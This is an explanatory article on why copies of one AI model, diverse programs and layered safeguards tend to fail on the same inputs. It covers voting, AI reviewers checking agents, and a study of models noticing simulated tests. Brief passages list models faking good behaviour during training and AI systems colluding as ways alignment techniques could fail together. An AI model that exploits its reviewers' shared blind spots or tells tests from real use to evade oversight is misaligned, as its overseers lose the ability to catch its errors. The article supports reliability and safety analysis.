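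Simulations based on real conversations reduce this problem. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, the model showed signs of suspecting a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Work in which a model edits files or uses other services is harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the testers want to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it a copy of the code and records of past responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4, shown a real and a simulated session side by side, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The model under test was the newer GPT-5.5, which might notice clues that the judge missed.

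## How often copies of one model fail on the same input

Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 100, and its developer sends every input to two copies in a system that fails only if both copies fail. If the copies failed independently, the system would fail on 1 input in 10,000. The true figure can be anywhere between that and 1 in 100, depending on whether the model's failures are spread evenly over its inputs or concentrated on a few of them.

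### Two copies, one input

As before, θ(x) is the chance that the model, sampled once, fails on input x. Its average over the operational profile is the overall failure rate, p.

Two copies that receive the same input have the same θ(x), but the software draws their random tokens separately. On that one input, the failure of one copy does not change the other's chance of failing, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

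P(both fail) = average of θ(x)².

To compare this with the independent figure, p², we need the variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs from input to input. It is the average squared distance between θ(x) and p:

variance of θ = average of (θ(x) − p)² = average of θ(x)² − p².

Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ.

A variance is never negative, so copies that receive the same input never do better than independent items. They do equally well only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input. The same reasoning extends to n copies:

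P(all n fail) = average of θ(x)ⁿ.

The copies fail independently on any given input, but their failures are correlated across inputs. If the first copy fails, the input is probably one of the harder ones, so the second copy is more likely to fail too. The chance that the second copy fails when the first has failed is p + (variance of θ)/p. The algebra is the same as for two pumps of the same model when the model's quality is uncertain, with the difficulty of the input in place of the quality of the pump.

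Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived these results for ordinary programs at NASA, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied majority votes among programs written by separate teams, and defined θ(x) as the share of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Even if the teams never meet, their programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for every input.

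The same mathematics applies to copies of a language model. An ordinary program gives the same output every time, so the chance element in the NASA model is which programmers wrote the programs. The formula therefore gives an average over all the pairs of programs that the population could have produced, and any actual pair may do better or worse. Copies of a language model draw new random tokens for every input, so for them the formula gives the long-run rate for one actual system. θ can also be measured for a language model, because a tester can ask it the same question a thousand times and count the failures. Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on θ and had to try out invented distributions.

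The formula assumes that sampling is random and that the copies do not communicate. If the software always picks the most likely token, θ(x) is 0 or 1 on every input, apart from rare rounding differences between chips. θ(x)² then equals θ(x), so two copies fail together as often as one fails alone. If one copy reads the other's answer, their failures may be linked even on a single input, and the formula no longer holds.

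### Three models that each fail 1% of the time

The following models are invented. Each fails on 1% of its inputs overall, and the names describe how the failures are spread.

| Model | Chance of failure, θ(x) | Two copies both fail | Three copies all fail | Majority vote of three fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 0.01 on every input | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| Patchy | 0.5 on 2% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100 |
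| Fixed | 1 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A majority vote of three copies fails if at least two of them fail, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on a given input. For the even model, this is about 34 times lower than the failure rate of one copy. For the patchy model, it is 0.5 on the difficult inputs, the same as for one copy, so the vote doesn't help.

Extra copies of the patchy model do help when one good copy is enough, for example when any copy can block a suspicious payment. Two copies would halve its failures, and ten would all miss the same bad payment only about once in 51,000 inputs. But the system would also block every legitimate payment that any of the ten flagged by mistake. Extra copies of the fixed model don't help in any arrangement.

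For a pair of copies, the equivalent of the beta factor is the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. That chance is 1% for the even model, 50% for the patchy one and 100% for the fixed one.

A test that samples each input once would show the same 1% failure rate for all three models, so testers have to sample each input at least twice to tell them apart. If they sampled each of 10,000 inputs twice, the even model would fail both times on about 1 input, the patchy model on about 50 and the fixed model on about 100.

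### Why one correlation figure is not enough

Researchers often summarise the link between copies with a single correlation coefficient, ρ. It is 0 if the copies fail independently and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses it to explain why adding voters eventually stops helping. The variance of the average of N votes is

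(p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With independent votes, this variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but with correlated votes it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. For copies that answer the same input, this limit equals the variance of θ. The patchy model has a ρ of about 0.5, so the average vote of a thousand copies has about the same variance as the average of two independent votes.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the same coefficient in a theory of groups of AI agents, meaning models that each work on a task and pass the result to other parts of a system. They assume that, with probability ρ, all the agents in a group share one outcome, and that otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. They conclude that shared errors can outweigh any gain from combining answers. They support this with mathematical proofs and simulations, but ran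 no new experiments on language models.

With ρ at about 0.5 and p at 1%, two copies in their model fail together on about 1 input in 200, as in the patchy model. A majority vote of three copies fails on about 1 input in 200 in their model, but on 1 in 100 in the patchy model. The vote therefore halves the failure rate in their model and leaves it unchanged in the patchy model, although pairs of copies are equally correlated in both. For this kind of reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could describe how programs fail together, and they kept the whole function θ(x).

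### An experiment with two copies

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the independence assumption directly by giving pairs of agents small retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit and a watchlist. Ordinary code scored the results, so mistakes by a judging model could not affect the count. They preregistered the main test, fixing its hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis before collecting any results.

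In the main test, the first agent handed its work to the second, and each had to satisfy its own set of rules. Both ran mistral-small-24b, a small model from the company Mistral. Over 6,000 missions, the first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90.0%. With independent failures, that share would have been about 24%.

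Whether this overlap is harmful depends on the system. When a task needs both agents to succeed, overlapping failures help because they spoil fewer missions in total. Both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38% expected if their failures were independent. When the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, the pair fails two and a half times as often as it would if their failures were independent.

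A handoff can also produce joint failures without any shared weakness, because the second agent may fail after receiving bad work. That would be a cascade, not a common-cause failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran two other arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's output. In one, two agents worked in parallel, and in the other, at least two of three agents had to succeed. In the group of three, two agents always ran mistral-small-24b, while the third ran a different model in some versions of the test. Whichever model the third agent ran, the other two both failed on 83–85% of the missions where at least one of them failed.

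That overlap implies that when one of these copies failed, the other also failed about 91% of the time. This model is therefore much closer to the fixed model than to the patchy one. The low sampling temperature (0.2) probably contributed, because it makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, which pushes θ(x) towards 0 or 1.

A vote among such copies reduces failures very little. Each agent in the group of three failed about 39% of the time. If the agents failed independently, a vote that needs two of the three to succeed would fail on 33.8% of missions. With the dependence they measured, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate about 37%, though they present this as an illustration because how often pairs fail together does not determine how often all three do.

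Shared weights do not explain all of the overlap. When the second agent in the handoff ran a smaller Mistral model, both agents failed on 73.6% of the missions where at least one failed. With a Google model, the figure was 79.5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted less overlap between models from different vendors than between models from the same vendor, and report that this prediction failed. The smaller Mistral model failed more often by itself, which lowered its overlap figure. A measure unaffected by such differences showed no clear gap between the two substitutes.

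Sharing a model had a larger effect in the arrangements without contact, where switching to a different model reduced the overlap by 19–22 percentage points. In the group of three, however, the overlap between different models was still above 60%, so many of the missions were evidently hard for any model of this size.

Mistral-small-24b is a weak model for these tasks, and the result may not carry over to models that rarely fail. In a secondary test, Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the first agent in the handoff with Grok 4.5, a much stronger model from xAI, and kept mistral-small-24b as the second. Grok failed on 1.7% of 1,901 missions. The second agent's failure rate also fell, to 5.9%, probably because it received better work. The second agent failed on all 33 missions that Grok failed, but the overlap dropped to 29% because it also failed on 80 that Grok got right. None of the tests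 paired two copies of a strong model, so the study doesn't show how closely the failures of such copies coincide.

The tests were also limited to one day and to retail and finance tasks. The same people wrote the rules and the scoring code, which could affect the overall failure rates but is less likely to explain the differences between arrangements.

### A guarantee that does not assume independence

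The Fréchet bounds are usually too wide to be useful here. If four copies each succeed 75% of the time, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 75%. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring how often the copies succeed together.

Four copies can pass or fail a mission in 16 patterns. Testers record how often each copy passes, and how often each pair and each group of three pass together. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then considers every set of probabilities for the 16 patterns that fits those records, with a margin for sampling error. The guaranteed minimum is the lowest chance that all four pass in any of those sets.

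In a test of four copies of mistral-small-24b on 717 missions, the pass rates of single copies and pairs implied that all four would pass at least 24.6% of the missions. Adding the pass rates of groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.2%. All four passed 53.3% of the missions. The program is for cases where testers have only tested parts of the system together, because if they can run the whole system on every mission, they can count its successes.

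A 95% limit calculated from a standard statistical model of dependence can be wrong much more than 5% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case in which the fitted model matched the failure rates for single copies and pairs but not for groups of three. The linear program's guarantee held in every simulation. The fitted model's limit was correct in only 72 of 200 simulations with 250 missions, and in 2 of 200 with 2,000 missions, because more data narrowed the margin around the wrong answer.

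That guarantee covers the chance that every copy succeeds. For a redundant group, engineers would use the same search to find the highest possible chance that every copy fails. Either guarantee holds only for the missions, model versions and arrangement tested, and only if the missions are independent of one another. The number of patterns doubles with each added copy, which makes the method impractical for a chain of fifty agents.

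### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that voting among copies can work very well. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake per 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes in that many moves.

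Their system, called MAKER, gave each move to a new copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copy received the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The system kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. It completed the puzzle without an error.

If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by k votes is

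θᵏ / (θᵏ + (1 − θ)ᵏ).

With k = 3 and θ = 0.001, a vote goes wrong about 1 time in a billion, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 1 in 1,000. If θ is 0.1, a vote goes wrong about 1 time in 730. If θ is 0.6, it goes wrong 77% of the time, which is worse than using one copy.

Simple majority votes follow the same pattern, as long as we count a vote as failed whenever most of the copies are wrong.

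| Chance that one copy fails | Majority of 3 fails | Majority of 9 fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03% | About 1 in 80 million |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

Voting removes chance errors on inputs where the model usually gives the right answer, but it makes errors more likely on inputs where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can still win with less than half the votes, so Meyerson and colleagues require only that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy", meaning that it relies on chance differences between samples.

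Eckhardt and Lee asked whether there might be a best number of versions to run, and for copies of one model there can be. Suppose θ, the probability that a copy fails on a given input, is 0.6 on 1% of inputs, 0.1 on another 1% and 0 on the rest. One copy fails on 0.70% of inputs, a majority vote of three on 0.68% and a majority vote of nine on 0.73%. Voting reduces failures on the inputs where θ is 0.1 and increases them where θ is 0.6. With three copies the reduction is larger, but with nine the increase is larger.

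Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had some evidence that most errors would be random. They ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. But by the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate of double errors is still 3 in 10,000 moves, so the full puzzle could have contained about 300 of them. The completed run is much stronger evidence.

Even there, the errors were not fully independent. The first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than the one or two times expected from independent errors. This happened most when the system accepted very long answers or repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced the number of double errors, probably because excessive length and bad formatting are signs that the model has become confused.

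One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes to settle. Meyerson and colleagues published two wrong answers for it. In both, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and tried to put disk 13 there, although disk 2 was in the way. The right answer won, and its lead grew as they drew more samples.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each move has exactly one right answer and the system can compare answers character by character. The instructions also contained the full strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that tasks are harder when the model has to devise the strategy, and that a single move with a high θ can ruin a long task.

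They suggest rewording the input for each copy when plain resampling is not enough. This would help if a particular wording caused the error. Rewording would make each copy's chance of failure an average over wordings, which varies less from question to question than the chance for a single wording. But a new wording can also make things worse, as it did in the tests of Phi-4. If the model misunderstands the subject, it will probably fail under any wording.

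### Polling copies about what is true

Factual questions are less suited to voting than puzzle moves, because a popular misconception may be the model's most common answer. Suppose a model repeats a medical myth 70% of the time. A majority vote of three copies produces the myth 78% of the time, and a vote of nine produces it 90% of the time. The vote also makes the myth look better supported, since most of the copies agree.

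According to *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling for truthfulness can do no better than asking once and can amplify shared misconceptions. The paper also reports that Turkmen and colleagues found that correlated errors make the gains from majority voting level off. Polling different models doesn't always help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

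He and Yu consider committees of AI agents that approve changes to computer systems. In their example, several agents review a request to give an account write access to a live system. Every agent follows the voting procedure correctly, and the committee approves the request even though it breaks a security rule.

In He and Yu's analysis, a committee whose agents make different mistakes may fail to reach a decision, which is inconvenient but does not let a bad change through. If enough agents make the same mistake, the bad change goes ahead. A committee's average accuracy does not distinguish these cases, so He and Yu propose estimating how many agents could wrongly approve the same change, even in unusually bad cases.

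Testers could estimate how often a committee of copies of one model approves bad changes by giving it changes known to be bad and counting the approvals. If at least two of three copies must approve, the rate is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³ over those changes, where θ is the chance that one copy approves a given change.

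## Whether different models and safeguards fail independently

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs, so engineers who want a useful backup look for something different. In this approach, called design diversity, separate teams design two or more items to do the same job, often by different methods. The best-known software version is N-version programming, where several teams write programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer.

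*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how two aircraft makers took different approaches to software diversity. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340, though it did not rely on the diversity to get the aircraft certified. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777. It argued that keeping teams apart would restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

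Diverse programs protect a system only if they fail on different inputs. In the 1980s, most advocates assumed that separately written programs would.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor, by checking 15 conditions such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already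 been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Even programs by students at different universities failed together, and one from Virginia and one from California did so 325 times, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

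Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and all 37 were among the 231.

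About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for every programmer. Another possibility is that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes but miss the common ones.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalising their result, which comes from one small program written mostly by people with less than a year of outside experience, although the most experienced programmer's version shared several faults with the others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

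In the experiment, groups of three programs that voted were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, according to Littlewood and colleagues. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have been several hundred times more reliable. Reliability varied widely, and some groups of three did worse than some single programs. Other controlled experiments also found an average gain from diversity.

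Butler and Finelli say in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that a particular pair of programs fails independently at the failure rates aviation requires. They say the pair would need as much testing as a single program with the same target failure rate.

### Two failure functions instead of one

Eckhardt and Lee's model, which also describes copies of one AI model, has a single failure function θ(x) because every team draws its program from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allows the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes, so each method has its own failure function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x).

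On any one input the two programs still fail independently, so both fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B,

where p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates. The covariance is the average of (θ_A(x) − p_A) × (θ_B(x) − p_B). It is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent items. For two copies of one model the two functions are the same, and the covariance becomes the variance of θ.

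Suppose half of a system's inputs are arithmetic questions and half are legal ones. Model A fails on 1.9% of the arithmetic questions and 0.1% of the legal ones, and model B does the reverse, so each fails on 1% of inputs overall (invented figures).

| Pair | Both fail, per 100,000 inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Two copies of model A | 18.1 |
| Two independent items | 10 |
| Model A and model B | 1.9 |

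A mixed pair of models fails together no more often than the average of the two same-model pairs. This is because the square of θ_A(x) − θ_B(x) is never negative, so the average of θ_A × θ_B is at most the midpoint between the average of θ_A² and the average of θ_B². A mixed pair can still fail together more often than two copies of the better model if the other model is poor enough.

Mathematically, the covariance can be positive or negative, but it has usually been positive for programs written by people. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs, now make the experiment cheap to repeat.

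### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them. Each combination of agent system and model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers in the 200 acceptance tests, leaving 48 programs for the million-input test.

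Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. About 85 of those 115 expected coincidences come from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times, which makes the excess look milder than Knight and Leveson's. The Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

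Most of the shared failures come from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. Agents from different vendors made this mistake, in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least one test, 81 failed exactly the same tests.

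Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguity about one of the angle calculations affected some programs. The circle mistake looks like a simple geometry error.

Ron and colleagues then tested every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, taking the majority vote in each group. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

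Voting helps almost entirely by removing mistakes that few programs share. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 tests. About 31% of the groups would then contain at least two of those 18 and fail 419 times each, for an average of 131 failures per group. If so, the shared mistake caused an average of 157 failures per program, and voting reduced that only to 131. Voting also removed an average of 230 other failures per program, most of which came from the one very poor program. Independent programs would have averaged about 0.3 failures per group.

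In Eckhardt and Lee's notation, θ(x) is 18/48, or 0.375, on those 419 tests. Voting still helped slightly there because θ(x) is below one half.

The study covers one specification, with one attempt per combination. The specification has also been public since 1986, so the models' training data may include it or discussions of it.

### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

*When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. The models ranged from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small open models. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%).

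The group's co-failure rate is the share of inputs on which every model fails. It limits the accuracy of any system that chooses among the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right. On these problems, no such system could score above 94.8%, and the best single model scored 83.6%.

Researchers more often report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs. Chen used a Gaussian copula to estimate from pairwise data how often all the models would fail together. This method gives each model a hidden score on every question and counts the model as wrong when the score falls below a cut-off. Chen set the correlations between the scores to match, as closely as possible, how often each pair of models was wrong together, and then simulated 400,000 questions. All 67 models failed on 2.3% of them, less than half the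 observed rate.

Pairwise figures do not determine the joint failure rate, so a better formula for combining them would not solve this. For example, three models might answer the same 100 questions and each get 20 wrong.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions each model gets wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Questions each pair gets wrong together | 4 | 4 |
| Questions all three get wrong | 4 | 0 |

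In this example, two groups of three models answer the same 100 questions, and each model gets 20 wrong. In the first group, the only shared failures are four questions that all three models get wrong. In the second, each pair fails together on a different four questions, which the third model gets right. Every pair in both groups looks independent, since 20% of 20% is 4%. If all three models were independent, they would fail together on 0.8% of questions, but the actual rate is 4% in the first group and zero in the second. Bhardwaj and colleagues had to measure groups of three because pairwise failure rates don't show how often all three models fail together.

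Chen thinks that a small set of questions defeats every model. Call the share of such questions π, and suppose that on the rest each model errs independently with probability a. The co-failure rate of m models is then

π + (1 − π) × aᵐ.

In an invented example where every model fails on 5% of questions (π) and each fails independently on 20% of the rest (a), two models fail together on 8.8% of questions, three on 5.8% and ten on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%. The Gaussian copula cannot represent questions that every model fails, so its predicted rate falls towards zero as the group grows. Chen's data fit this pattern. A simpler copula with one correlation for all pairs was accurate for groups of two, but its prediction for all 67 models was too low by a factor of about 2.5.

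Seventeen problems are few to draw a conclusion from. The 95% interval for the co-failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so its lower end is not far above the copula's 2.3%. A few errors in the answer key could also inflate the rate, because models that answered those problems correctly would be marked wrong. The study is a preprint by one author. In some support of the result, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 programming problems.

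The test format also greatly affects how often all the models fail on the same question. When 52 of the models answered 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one model got each question right. Chen then asked 79 of these questions without the answer options, and every model tested was wrong on 10 of them (12.7%). With only a few options, some model in a large group will usually happen to pick the right one, so multiple-choice tests make a diverse group look safer than it would be in open-ended work.

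Chen's results on voting agree with Littlewood and Miller's mathematics. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote scored lower on average than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on the harder questions, because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, combining three different models scored about 2.7 points higher than combining three samples from the best model.

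### Better models and shared errors

Kim and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Chen, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tasks and found that the models shared many of their errors. The overlap was greater among more accurate models and among models from the same provider. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a similar finding by Goel and colleagues, who argue that this overlap weakens the case for using models to oversee other models.

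Models can fail together less often even when their failures are more correlated. Suppose two older models each fail on 20% of inputs, and the second fails 40% of the time when the first does, so they fail together on 8% of inputs. Two newer models each fail on 5%, and the second fails 60% of the time when the first does, so they fail together on only 3%. Multiplying the failure rates, as if the failures were independent, would give 4% for the older pair and 0.25% for the newer one. The first estimate is too low by a factor of two and the second by a factor of twelve. The assumption of independence can therefore become less accurate as models improve, even while the systems become more reliable.

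Ghanem argues that buying from a second vendor may not help much, partly because vendors train on much of the same public text and code. He cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and the models made broadly the same errors.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Safeguards that are not separate models can also share weaknesses. Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, and developers increasingly plan to combine several of them so that the system stays safe if one fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this plan depends heavily on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10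 if the same conditions defeated them all.

They considered seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
- AI capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human ability.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally.
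- Judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
- A model carries the lessons of its safety training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

The counts below come from their summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the higher-rated ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
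| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change the internal values linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |
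| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

All five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. These three techniques take the fewest resources to add to current training methods, but on this analysis a developer who used all three would still be exposed to all five conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining debate with representation engineering.

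The table is based on judgement, not measurement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It is also inconsistent with their text in places. They write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to faked good behaviour and to collusion, but the table lists it as vulnerable to neither.

A yes-or-no entry is also a weak guide to joint failure. Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if there is a "non-negligible chance" that the technique fails under it. Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of arising, and two techniques each fail half the time under that condition and never otherwise. Each then fails 5% of the time. Both fail together 2.5% of the time if their failures under the condition are independent, and 5% of the time if they fail for the same reason. These figures are far above the 0.25% from multiplying the two failure rates, but the table would be the same in either case.

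The choice of conditions probably makes the overlap look larger than it is. Dung and Mai chose general conditions that are likely to affect many techniques and left out specific ones, such as whether a false argument persuades a human judge as easily as a true one. They also left out monitoring and deployment restrictions, which they consider promising and which may fail in quite different ways.

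The combinations may also be weaker than they look. Debate and representation engineering provide redundancy only if either would be enough by itself. Nobody has shown that debate would be enough, and Dung and Mai know of no developer that has built it into a state-of-the-art language model.

### A fault tree for an agent and its reviewer

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. A second AI model reviews every payment, and an ordinary program then checks the amount and the account number against fixed rules. A wrong payment goes out only if all three of these things happen:

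- A wrong payment goes out (AND gate)
  - The agent makes an error (1 in 100)
  - The reviewer misses the error
  - The ordinary program misses the error (1 in 10)

All the figures are invented. Suppose the company tested the reviewer by planting errors in a set of payments, and it missed 1 in 100. An analyst who put that number into the tree would get

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 wrong payment in 100,000.

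Now suppose the reviewer runs the same model as the agent and tends to misread the same invoices. If it misses 90% of the agent's own errors, the result is

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009, or 9 wrong payments in 10,000.

That is 90 times the first answer.

| Reviewer | Share of the agent's errors it misses | Wrong payments per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 10 |
| Same model as the agent | 90% | 9 |
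| Different model, with partly shared errors | 50% | 5 |
| Independent of the agent | 1% | 0.1 |

The same-model reviewer prevents only one wrong payment in ten. A second ordinary check that also missed one error in ten, independently of the first, would prevent nine in ten.

The 90% is an illustration, not a measured rate for reviewers. It is close to what Bhardwaj and colleagues found when copies of one small model did the same task, but spotting an error may be easier for a reviewer than avoiding it is for an agent. On the other hand, Ghanem cites work by Panickssery and colleagues showing that models used as judges recognise and favour their own writing.

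Ghanem's formula for the chance that an error gets past a reviewer has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's. It multiplies the agent's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate and adds a covariance. He suggests measuring the dependence by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. This ratio is 1 if the two are independent, and here it is 90. Measuring it takes a lot of data. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 300 real errors, all of them caught, to show that a reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the agent's errors. An agent that errs once in 100 payments would have to process about 30,000 payments to make that many errors.

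The ordinary program's failures may also depend on the reviewer's. If the program also misses every error that slips past an independent reviewer, the rate of wrong payments is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. Whatever the reviewer does, no more than 1 payment in 1,000 can be wrong if the program really misses only 1 in 10 of the agent's errors.

Ghanem expects ordinary programs and mathematical proofs to restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, but they do not catch mistakes in the rules. For example, if a fraudster has put a false account number on the company's list of approved suppliers, the agent will pay it, and the payment will pass both the reviewer's and the program's checks because it matches the list.

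## What shared weights mean for thousands of deployed copies

Most deployed copies never check each other's work. While one copy pays a company's invoices, others answer customers or write code elsewhere, and none is a backup for the rest. The operator needs to know how many copies will fail on a given day and how bad the worst day could be.

### The same average, a different spread

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day (invented figures). The average is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 failures a day, however the failures are related to one another, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Replacing the copies with 10,000 different models that had the same failure rate as the copies would not change the average.

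If the copies fail independently, there are between 4 and 16 failures on about 96% of days, and a day with no failures comes about once in 60 years. At the other extreme, where a single cause makes every copy fail at once, there are no failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and 10,000 failures on the remaining day. The last column of the table assumes that the company's staff can fix 100 failures a day.

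| How failures arrive | Average per day | Days with no failures | Failures on a bad day | Failures beyond the staff's capacity, per 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered | 10 | Almost none | About 16 | 0 |
| 500 copies on 1 day in 50 | 10 | 98% | 500 | 8,000 |
| All copies on 1 day in 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 10,000 | 9,900 |

An insurer that pays a fixed sum per failure expects to pay the same for all three fleets, though it needs far larger reserves for the last one. The difference between the fleets matters much more to anyone who has to step in when a copy fails.

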